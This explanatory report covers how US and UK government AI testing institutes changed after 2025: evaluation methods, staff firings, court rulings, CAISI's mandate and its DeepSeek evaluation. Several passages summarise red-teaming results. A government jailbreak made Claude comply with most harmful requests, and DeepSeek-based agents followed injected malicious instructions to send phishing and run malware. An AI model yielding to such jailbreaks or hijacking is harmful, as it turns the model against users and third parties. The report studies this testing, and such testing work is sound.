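# How political change has affected government AI testing in the United States and Britain since 2025

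## What government AI testing requires and what existed in January 2025

The United States and Britain each run a small government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or build a biological weapon. Both date from November 2023. The American body has changed its name twice since it opened as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The British body (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government renamed it the AI Security Institute.

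Both institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies make these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In January 2025 neither institute could compel a company to hand over a model, so both relied on voluntary agreements, which are contracts or memoranda in which a developer agrees to give a government body access to its models.

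Since then, politicians in both countries have changed the institutes' names, leaders and instructions. The harm these changes could do depends on what testing requires and how capable the two institutes were when Donald Trump returned to office.

### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of what a determined user can get it to do. Testers examine the model itself, such as GPT-4, rather than the products that other firms build on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* makes this distinction. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the model's public release.

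Government testers need access to AI models, and the terms of that access limit what they can test. In 2023 British officials asked the companies for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. The companies refused, and the officials dropped the request after realizing that a chat interface was enough for the tests they planned, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the government's tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to put classified information into the models. A tester who wants to know whether a model can help with a dangerous virus therefore asks about a harmless one. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that a model that gives detailed advice on the harmless virus can do the same for the dangerous one.

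Next the testers build or choose tasks. Public benchmarks are cheap and often come with human scores, but the answers may be in a model's training data. In late 2024, UK AISI's cyber suite combined 15 challenges from a public competition with 32 that its staff and outside specialists in offensive hacking had written privately. In each, the model had to find a "flag", usually a random string of characters, in a target system. Expert reviewers rated the difficulty of every task on a scale from a technically literate novice to a well-resourced state.

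The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the process in the technical report on their joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran the model in a loop. Software sent it the task, a list of tools and the history so far. The model proposed an action, and the software ran the command in an isolated virtual machine and returned the output. Staff first tried this on a set of practice tasks, read the results by hand to see where the set-up was limiting the model, and fixed the prompts and environments before running the full set.

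Giving a model better tools can change its test results. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, Claude scored well below human experts unaided, but slightly above them when US AISI gave it a Python interpreter loaded with standard biology packages. UK AISI also had experts give the model hints or correct single steps on hacking tasks it had failed, to find out how little help it needed to succeed.

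A raw score means little without a baseline, so the testers compare it with human results and with earlier models' scores. Finally, they report to the developer. US AISI and UK AISI sent Anthropic their initial findings before the release and warned that these did not indicate whether the model was safe to release. They also acknowledged that real users, with more time, would probably find ways to draw out more of the model's capabilities and bypass its safeguards.

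Outsiders had the same worry. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about an earlier UK AISI test of that model in June 2024, infers from Anthropic's account that the testers had very shallow access and could have missed abilities that users would later discover. This is weak evidence about that particular test because it relies on what Anthropic didn't mention, but any short test by outsiders could miss abilities in this way.

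### What testing capacity consists of

Testing capacity consists of the people, tools, computing power, secure access and developer cooperation that a government body needs to test AI. Some of this capacity remains when staff leave.

Software survives staff departures best. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* records that UK AISI released Inspect, its platform for running evaluations, as open-source software in May 2024. US AISI later used Inspect to run a public set of hacking challenges. It also used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse) that UK AISI had written. Task suites, published methods and signed memoranda also remain after the people who wrote them leave.

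Test tasks become too easy as models improve, however. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that models succeed on an average of 50% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. A suite that mostly tests at or below that level, as the British one did in 2024, soon stops distinguishing between strong models, so someone has to write harder tasks. UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* reports that thousands of hours of labour went into the institute's suites.

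Elicitation depends almost entirely on the skill of staff. A manual can describe how one model failed, but the next will fail in some other way. The version of OpenAI's o1 model that the institutes tested in late 2024 kept making mistakes with tool use and output formatting. Staff had to notice this in the transcripts, rewrite prompts, add simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, and run the whole evaluation again.

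Security clearances are also granted to individuals. A government tester needs people who can judge whether a result matters for a real attack. For o1, US AISI drew on specialists from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

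Personal contacts at the companies are just as hard to hand over. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, left OpenAI in October 2023 for a much smaller government salary, according to TIME's *Jade Leung*. People with that background know whom to call when access fails during a test, and they can return to industry at any time. Hiring and keeping talent was already a stated priority by February 2024, when techUK's *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024) listed notable arrivals, including Irving, and one notable loss.

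Testing also requires money, mainly for computing power and secure systems, both of which affect results. In the 2024 tests, the two institutes spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and they warned that this might make their scores understate the models' abilities.

### Two young institutes

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government set up in spring 2023, modelled on the country's COVID-19 vaccine unit. In May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and persuaded each to promise access to new models before release. He announced "early or priority access" in June, while his staff were still working out what the phrase meant, TIME reported. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. A year later the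 institute said it had tested 16 models. It did not publish most of that work, citing security and intellectual property.

US AISI began that month as part of NIST's response to President Biden's executive order on AI, according to ANSI's *US AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to make their testing compatible. On 29 August 2024 US AISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a memorandum of understanding with each company, which set terms for US AISI to receive major new models before and after their release. The institute planned to work closely with UK AISI and suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were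 not legally binding. US AISI had held formal access for less than five months when the administration changed in January 2025.

There are few firm figures for the size of either institute. UK AISI said in May 2024 that its technical team had more than 30 researchers. Neither its anniversary account that November nor NIST's announcement of the August agreements gives a headcount. The best funding figure comes from TIME, which reported in January 2025 that UK AISI had £100 million in public funding, around ten times the budget of its American counterpart, whose staff worked in mouldy offices in Maryland and Colorado. The article does not specify how many years the £100 million covers, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

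### The joint tests of late 2024

The institutes used this capacity in two joint evaluations, running separate tests and discussing method and interpretation with each other. The table gives the main scores, with the best comparison model in brackets. A hacking task counts as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
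| Public release | 22 October 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| Institutes publish results | 19 November 2024 | 18 December 2024 |
| Areas tested | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, cyber, software and AI development |
| US AISI: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK AISI: apprentice-level hacking tasks | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US AISI: improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human result) | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
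| UK AISI: software engineering tasks | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK AISI: general reasoning tasks | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The official documents contain two small errors. The Claude report once gives the release date as 10 October, but its introduction, the model's version number and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* all point to 22 October. The o1 report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gives the model's score on apprentice-level hacking as 46% in its opening findings but 36% in its detailed results. NIST's summary also gives 36%.

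Most of the gaps between models were small, and the institutes warned that the smaller ones could be noise. Even the same model's score varied between reports. The upgraded Claude scored 36% on 14 apprentice-level tasks in November and 46% on 13 such tasks in December. With so few tasks, one more success raises the score by seven or eight points. The clearest capability finding was that o1 solved every public hacking challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did.

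UK AISI tested the new Claude model's safeguards with a jailbreak it had tuned on the previous version and left unchanged. On a public set of harmful requests, the new model complied 78% of the time on a single try, and with 98% of the requests within five tries. When Claude was working as an agent, a simple template attack raised its compliance from 13% to 84%. The institutes published no such test for o1, and the version they received lacked some of the protections planned for release.

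The institutes disclosed only that they had "a limited period" for testing before release. It was short enough to weaken the tests. UK AISI wrote that time constraints prevented it from estimating the upper limit of o1's hacking ability. In the Claude test, some of its software tasks did not get the intended number of attempts, and it suspected that a few technical faults had been counted as the model's failures.

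The public learned the results four weeks after Claude's release and 13 days after o1's. UK AISI withheld its biology findings both times. OpenAI's safety document, the *o1 System Card* (2024), mentions the government tests in one sentence without giving the results. Without the institutes' reports, outsiders would have known only that the tests took place.

The baseline in January 2025 was respectable but modest. Two governments could test a leading model before release, with private tasks and specialist help, and publish the method in detail. TIME judged that UK AISI had yet to prove its testing could make models safer, and noted that the institute often did not disclose whether companies had acted on its findings.

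### Why a change of government could reach them

The Biden administration set up US AISI by executive decision, without an act of Congress, so a later president could undo it without asking Congress. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026) describes a bill the committee passed in 2024 to authorize a similar testing centre, but the bill never became law. Congress also funds agencies through appropriations, normally one year at a time.

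The institute's staff were easier to dismiss because they were new. In January 2025 nobody could have worked there for longer than about fourteen months. US agencies can dismiss probationary employees, meaning people recently hired or moved to a new post, more easily than other civil servants. A new technical body has many such employees, and at the institute they held skills and knowledge that could not be kept in documents.

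Because access is voluntary, a developer can also stop cooperating if it thinks the government no longer cares, or if it fears what officials will do with the findings. Irving told TIME that UK AISI wanted to stay on good terms with the companies, and that a "purely voluntary regime" left it little choice.

UK AISI was exposed in much the same way, since it had no statute behind it either. A new government could decide whether to keep it. Labour did so after defeating Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024, and announced plans to give the institute a basis in law.

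There were reasons to expect the same in Washington. Many Republicans disliked anything resembling regulation, but many also favoured AI rules centred on national security. An October 2024 memorandum from Biden had given US AISI a part in classified testing with the National Security Agency. Elon Musk, whom Trump had picked to help lead cuts to federal spending, had long warned about the risks of advanced AI. US AISI also had an advantage over its richer British partner because the leading developers were American companies. TIME thought it better placed to secure access to their models if it ever had to do so alone.

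## The firings at NIST in early 2025

When Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, US AISI lost its political backing but stayed open, as Meyer (2025) noted a month later in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*. By then, the institute seemed about to disappear because most of its staff were new and the administration had begun dismissing new federal employees in bulk.

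That campaign also started on 20 January, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, emailed department heads. It told them to identify every employee on probation and decide promptly whether to keep them, according to court filings described in States Newsroom's *Fired fed workers won their jobs back* (2025). Trump also froze federal hiring. On 28 January OPM sent federal workers an email titled "A Fork in the Road", which offered them deferred resignation, as Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On* recounts. Those who accepted would resign but keep drawing full pay for months.

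NIST was losing its leaders at the same time. Its director, Laurie Locascio, left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute. Elizabeth Kelly, US AISI's first director, left on 5 February, a year after her appointment. She had overseen the access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported that her exit left the institute's direction unclear. Her departure under a new president was not very surprising. *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs* (Whitford, 2025) reports that, as an economic policy aide to Biden, she had helped write the order that Trump had just revoked.

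The following week Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Axios reported in *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) that US AISI's staff had not been invited to the summit.

### The forecast and the outcome

On 19 February the news site Axios reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs imminently. Unnamed sources put the number at 497, including 74 postdoctoral researchers. Many of the rest worked on the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing and research in the United States. The sources expected NIST to lose 57% of its CHIPS staff working on incentives and 67% of those working on research. Axios wrote that US AISI "is gutted", although the dismissals had not yet happened.

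Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported more cautiously the same day that some employees had received verbal notice. Officials had not settled the final scope of the firings, and US AISI's staff "could" face cuts. Meyer nevertheless wrote the next day that the institute seemed to be "effectively done for".

Axios reported that NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees on Monday 3 March, about 15% of the number its sources had expected. It said that 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and that no technical staff were among those dismissed. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave the same total and CHIPS figures. One dismissed employee told Nextgov that two-thirds of the CHIPS staff had gone. If that estimate is right, the forecast was close for CHIPS but badly wrong for the AI institute.

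The evidence therefore does not support the claim that the firings gutted US AISI. The claim began as a forecast, and pages such as the forum post *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports* still repeat the forecast without saying what happened afterward. By late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the institute had narrowly avoided major cuts. A June presentation by NIST (2025) confirmed that the institute would continue within NIST under a new name, CAISI.

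Some of the institute's staff may still have lost their jobs. Axios attributed the statement about technical staff to unnamed sources and did not define "technical". Neither outlet identified where the other 31 people worked, so some could have been administrative or policy staff at US AISI.

The reason the cut shrank is also unclear. Shortly before the dismissals, a federal court in California ruled that OPM lacked the authority to order other agencies to fire people. The ruling could have let the Commerce Department spare NIST's specialists, but the timing is the only evidence for this explanation.

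### Why probation exposed the institute

Probation usually lasts for a federal employee's first year or two in a job. An agency can normally lay off large numbers of established staff only through a reduction in force, a formal process with its own rules on notice.

Officials could shrink the government quickly by dismissing employees on probation, but this selected people by their start date, regardless of the value of their work. The 497 employees in the forecast made up about 15% of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff. Dismissing everyone on probation would have removed a much larger share of US AISI, which was so new that most of its staff were on probation.

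The institute's recruitment made this worse. *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, pointed out that most of NIST's experts on catastrophic risks had only recently left the private sector, because serious government work on AI safety was new. These experts had the most current knowledge of how companies build models, but they were also the easiest to dismiss.

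Axios wrote in February that it was too early to tell whether officials were targeting the institute for its work or because its staff were easy to fire. Court filings show that probation did not make dismissal automatic and that the government decided how many people to keep at each agency. Commerce had dismissed 791 of its roughly 9,000 probationary employees by 3 March, or about 9%. The Treasury dismissed 46% of its own, and the US Agency for International Development dismissed 92%.

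### What the courts did for Commerce staff

Court rulings covered the Commerce Department but did little to put people back to work. In one of the two main lawsuits, filed in California, unions and civic groups challenged OPM's role in the firings. On 13 March, Judge William Alsup ordered six departments, not including Commerce, to reinstate dismissed probationary staff. In the other lawsuit, filed in Maryland, Democratic attorneys general challenged the same firings. Judge James Bredar issued a temporary order the same day covering 18 agencies, including Commerce, according to FedScoop's *Agencies that fired 25,000 federal workers comply with court-ordered reinstatements* (2025). The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of March 17, 2025* (2025) lists NIST among the bodies covered by the Maryland order.

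Bredar reasoned that the government had claimed to be firing people for poor performance but was actually carrying out a reduction in force, and so had to follow the procedures for one, which include notifying states of large layoffs.

The Commerce Department formally complied with the court order. On 17 March its acting general counsel wrote to dismissed employees that they had their jobs back but would be on paid administrative leave, as Bloomberg Law's *Commerce Moves to Reinstate Terminated Employees Per Court Order* (2025) reported. The department told the court that it had reinstated 27 people earlier, had put the other 764 on leave, and planned to return them to full duty within a week. But it told staff at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which accounted for most of the department's dismissals, that they could remain off duty until the litigation ended.

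On 1 April Bredar followed his temporary order with a preliminary injunction that bound Commerce and other agencies, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Trump Admin for Mass Firings* (2025). The injunction protected employees in Washington, D.C., and in the 19 states that had sued, including Maryland and Colorado, where NIST has its main sites. An appeals court paused it eight days later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Freed to Fire Federal Workers as Court Pauses Hold* (2025).

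Commerce then dismissed the reinstated NOAA workers again and backdated the dismissals to February, Douglas and Volcovici reported for Reuters. Their report names only NOAA, so it doesn't establish what happened to the 73 people from NIST.

In September the appeals court held that the states had no standing to sue, according to Law360's *State of Maryland v. USDA* (2025). Later that month Alsup ruled in his final decision in California that OPM had unlawfully required about 25,000 dismissals across the government. The Washington State Attorney General confirms that this ruling applied to Commerce.

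Alsup ordered agencies to send each fired worker a letter by 14 November stating that performance was not the reason for the dismissal, according to Nextgov's *Trump's mass probationary firings were illegal, judge concludes* (2025). He did not order agencies to rehire anyone. He said the Supreme Court had already rejected that remedy and many of the workers had found new jobs.

### Losses outside the count of dismissals

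The 73 dismissals were a small part of NIST's losses. More than 700 people left the agency in 2025, and its workforce shrank by 17%, according to *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026), which used OPM data. Only about 80 took deferred resignation, and NIST completed no reductions in force. Even if the total includes all 73 dismissed employees, more than 500 people left in other ways, such as ordinary resignation or retirement.

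The administration wanted some of these departures. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, had spoken of putting federal workers "in trauma", and Eos reports that he wanted them to leave voluntarily.

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which works on AI and cybersecurity, lost about 89 people over the year, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left. Its director, Kevin Stine, gave the staff numbers in early 2026, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The laboratory is separate from the AI institute, but NIST expected the two to collaborate regularly, so the institute had fewer colleagues to call on.

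Public statements confirm three senior departures early in the year. Besides Locascio and Kelly, NIST lost Elham Tabassi, its chief AI adviser and the lead author of its AI Risk Management Framework, a widely used guide for companies. Tabassi had more than 25 years of civil service experience. Brookings (2025), a Washington think tank, announced on 30 January that she would direct its AI programme from 10 March. The reports of mass firings came three weeks after that announcement, so they cannot have caused her move.

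The evidence about another group of departures is weaker. In spring 2025 Cybersecurity Dive, citing two unnamed people, reported that Matthew Scholl, Tim Hall, David Ferraiolo and roughly ten others were leaving NIST's Computer Security Division. It gave 30 April as the date of Scholl's exit. Offers of early retirement and buyouts had followed the deferred-resignation email, and the division lost more than 20% of the 95 federal employees it had in February. These people worked on encryption and security standards, so their departures are little evidence of what happened to US AISI's own testers.

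Less is publicly known about the institute's technical leaders. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* introduced Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as the institute's head of AI safety in 2024. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models for abilities relevant to national security. NIST's staff page, *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), still lists him in that post, but it was last updated in April 2024, so it does not show whether he stayed through 2025. NIST's overall figures do not show this either, because they do not report the institute separately.

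The science agencies in Zhang's data also hired few people, with new employees making up no more than 2% of the workforce. The hiring freeze was still in force in February 2026 and had no end date. The White House had also told agencies to plan for no more than one hire for every four departures, according to AIP's *The Week of Mar 3, 2025* (2025). An established laboratory can manage under such a rule for a while by reassigning staff, but this is much harder for a young institute that needs new specialists for each generation of models. Unless US AISI obtained exemptions, the freeze probably harmed its testing more than the dismissals of 3 March did.

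### The arguments over the cuts

The administration defended the firings mainly as a way to shrink the government. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting project associated with Elon Musk, was reducing staff across the government, and probationary workers were the quickest to remove. In court, the government argued that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had only given guidance and that each agency had made its own decisions. After the March rulings, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt accused the judge of trying to take over executive powers (Michigan Public, 2025).

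Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI at his confirmation hearing in January 2025. He favoured a "light-touch" approach based on standards, like NIST's work in cybersecurity. He also planned to review the Commerce Department's AI initiatives, which left him free to change the institute's work without dismissing its experts.

Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy called the savings from the firings "trivial" and warned that the country would lose its means of spotting nuclear and biological risks from AI. Jim Secreto, a Commerce official under Biden, told Axios that even a secretary who wanted a different policy would do better to keep the nonpartisan technical staff who could carry it out. A former senior Commerce staffer conceded that the damage might not show in the short term, but expected it to become dangerous later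 that the government knew less about the most powerful models.

Business groups also objected, which is more telling because many of the other critics had worked for Biden or campaigned for AI safety and could be expected to oppose the firings. Five groups, including the trade associations TechNet and the Telecommunications Industry Association, raised concerns afterward, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (2025).

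*A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025), published by the legal site Lawfare on 21 February, made the fullest argument that the cuts would hurt the administration itself. Kevin Frazier, a law and AI fellow at the University of Texas, noted that the government had struggled for years to hire AI experts, and that a special recruitment drive had brought in 250 by October 2024. He argued that Trump's goal of American dominance in AI required people who could carry out technical policy. Dismissing them would delay the president's plans and discourage others from applying. It might also encourage states to pass their own AI laws, creating the patchwork of rules that some conservative think tanks feared.

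Frazier also argued that NIST's staff were not holding back AI development, since the agency carries out policies that others set and offers recommendations. He was answering a possible defence of the layoffs, that removing Biden appointees who were too cautious about AI could speed up progress. His argument is stronger for the CHIPS programme than for US AISI. He granted that cuts to the institute were less surprising, since Biden had created it to reduce risks and the new administration did not intend to continue that agenda.

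His numbers come from the predicted cuts rather than the actual ones. He wrote that Trump had announced the plan to dismiss 497 people, but the figure came from Axios's unnamed sources. He also treated the group as about 500 AI experts, although many of them worked on semiconductors. The actual cut was about a seventh as large and, according to Axios, spared technical staff. His point about recruitment holds up better, because it does not depend on how many people lost their jobs. Anyone weighing a government post against a much higher salary in industry could see that NIST's newest employees had spent nearly two weeks expecting to be fired.

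## From US AI Safety Institute to CAISI in 2025

US AISI's technical staff apparently survived the dismissals of March 2025, but the administration had begun to change how officials described their work. The first reported change affected outside researchers. According to The National (2026), the institute had a consortium of about 200 industry partners, launched in 2024 to support "safe and trustworthy AI". In March 2025 NIST gave these partners new terms. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a copy of a WIRED article, reported that NIST had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and had cut references to tools for tracing the origin of content and labelling AI-generated content. NIST added a request to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

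The quoted wording is narrower than the headline, which suggests an order to change powerful models. It concerns what outside partners should bring to the consortium and does not tell the institute's own staff to stop testing for dangerous abilities. By April, however, Trump's directive against "ideological bias" had begun to reach government scientists too, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*.

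In late May the administration still planned to keep the word "safety" in the institute's name. One of Axios's sources had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work. The final announcement, five days after the Axios report, dropped "safety" from the name.

### The six tasks of June 2025

On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that US AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", but gave no examples. The complaint fits US AISI poorly, since the institute tested models by voluntary agreement and could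 not block a release. The next day, Carvão (2025), a senior fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, called the language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick also promised that CAISI would keep AI systems secure to national security standards.

Lutnick listed six tasks for CAISI, two of which continued US AISI's work with little change. CAISI would work with the rest of NIST to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and would help industry develop voluntary standards. It would also develop test methods with other parts of government, including the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. US AISI had similarly brought in specialists from several agencies to test o1.

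CAISI's third task, which covered the old institute's core work, was to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security. Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", but did not define "demonstrable". Read strictly, the word could exclude dangers that testers suspect but cannot yet show, which would defeat much of the purpose of testing a model before release. A looser reading would change little, because the joint tests of 2024 already concentrated on biology and hacking.

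Two more tasks concerned foreign AI. CAISI would compare American systems with those of "adversaries", and track the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It would also look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' models, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger. Looking for flaws takes the same skills as other model testing, but tracking adoption and competition is closer to market research or intelligence analysis.

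The last task differed most from the old institute's work. CAISI would represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and help secure American "dominance" of international standards. Under Biden, the Commerce and State Departments had hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. Foreign governments may now give less weight to CAISI's technical findings if CAISI is also lobbying against their laws.

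Lutnick also made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing and research on commercial AI. He kept it inside NIST and told it to coordinate with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.

Other officials described the change in more neutral terms. A week later, NIST described the contact role to an advisory committee in slides that omitted the complaint about censorship. In January 2026, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee summarized Lutnick's instructions without mentioning foreign influence or opposition to foreign regulation.

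The table compares the two mandates. The entries for US AISI draw on NIST's announcement of the August 2024 agreements, the consortium's earlier terms, and the founding aims summarized in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025).

| | US AISI | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept** | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
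| | Tests for dangerous abilities, including hacking and biology | Unclassified tests for "demonstrable" risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| | Measurement methods and voluntary guidance | Guidance and voluntary standards, with an emphasis on security |
| | Testing with other federal agencies | Testing with other federal agencies |
| **Added** | – | Comparing American and adversary models; tracking foreign adoption and competition |
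| | – | Looking for backdoors and foreign influence |
| | – | Resisting foreign regulation; seeking dominance of standards |
| | – | Acting as industry's main point of contact |
| **Dropped** | Research on reducing safety risks; suggesting safety improvements to developers | No stated equivalent beyond improving security |
| | Coordinating with other countries on reducing risk | Not mentioned |
| | Tracing content and labelling AI output (consortium) | Cut in March 2025 |
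| | Responsible AI and fairness (consortium) | Cut in March 2025 |

The cuts to the consortium's terms are the clearest losses. They resemble Britain's change in February, when the government said its renamed institute would no longer focus on bias and disinformation (Fortune, 2025). The loss of safety feedback is less certain, because nothing in Lutnick's list prevents a tester that finds a security flaw from telling the developer how to fix it.

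Some of the deleted work also continued elsewhere. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told senators in September that research on identifying AI-generated content was "very important to continue to fund", according to the transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2026). By then, the administration had proposed that NIST turn its deepfake evaluation programme into a formal guideline for forensic work. Courts could use the guideline to detect fake evidence, but it would not label AI-generated content for the public.

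### What the AI Action Plan added

The White House gave CAISI a much longer list of jobs when it published its AI strategy on 23 July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the strategy in an online archive of AI policy documents, names CAISI in 16 different recommendations, one of which appears twice word for word.

Four of the 16 concern model testing:

- evaluating frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers;
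- assessing adversaries' AI for security flaws and foreign influence;
- building evaluations with national security agencies and keeping them up to date;
- studying how far Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship, and publishing the results where appropriate.

Two others would have CAISI help the rest of government test AI, by contributing to guidelines for federal agencies and holding meetings on evaluation at least twice a year. Two more, on research, would have CAISI join a hackathon and a programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm. The programme would study how models work internally, how to keep them under human control and how to make them resist attack.

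Six recommendations deal with wider security: protecting AI companies from hackers and insiders, setting standards for secure data centres, sharing information on threats, writing an assurance standard for the intelligence agencies, preparing incident-response teams, and advising on the government's incident-response instructions. Another involves CAISI in collecting intelligence on foreign AI projects. The last is for NIST, CAISI and other agencies to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers. NIST's newest staff had faced mass dismissal a few months earlier.

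CAISI leads three of the 16 tasks: evaluating frontier models, adversaries' AI and the political content of Chinese models. It shares the lead on three more, which cover protecting AI companies, data-centre standards and incident response, and convenes the meetings on evaluation. In most of the other nine, it supports or works alongside other agencies. None of the recommendations comes with a budget. The security work could also pull staff away from model testing, since designing a secure data centre takes different expertise from testing whether a model can help build a weapon.

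The law firm Steptoe noted that the phrase "AI safety" appears nowhere in the plan, but found "seeming nods" to the subject under the heading of national security. The research programme on control and the inner workings of models is a good example. Safety researchers have long worked on both, and neither was in Lutnick's June list.

Kratsios also supported the testing work at the Senate hearing, where he said that his "number one priority" for NIST was the science of evaluating models, because even experts did not fully understand how to do it. He thought NIST should work out how to measure models reliably, and each agency or industry could then decide what to test for. Under this approach CAISI would mainly develop methods, whereas the plan also gives it the lead in testing frontier models.

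### The first DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's most prominent publication of 2025 followed from the new mandate. On 30 September, CAISI released an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention that January. The models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others built privately with universities and federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

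- **Ability:** the best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and hacking it solved over 20% more tasks.
- **Cost:** one American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance across 13 benchmarks.
- **Hijacking:** agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that tried to divert them from a user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.
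- **Jailbreaking:** R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.
- **Political content:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives.
- **Use:** downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

The performance results are plausible, and the use of private tests makes them harder to dismiss. Several of the other comparisons are weaker. NIST concluded that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", but it based this on only one American model. The summary gives ratios for hijacking and political narratives without the underlying rates, and a twelvefold difference means much less if both rates are low. The steep rise in downloads from January is unsurprising, because R1 came out that month.

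The jailbreak result depends heavily on the attack. American developers have had a strong reason to train their models against common jailbreaks, but UK AISI's own jailbreak still worked well on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. CAISI's result therefore shows that DeepSeek had weak defences against a familiar technique, not that the American models would refuse 92% of malicious requests from a skilled attacker.

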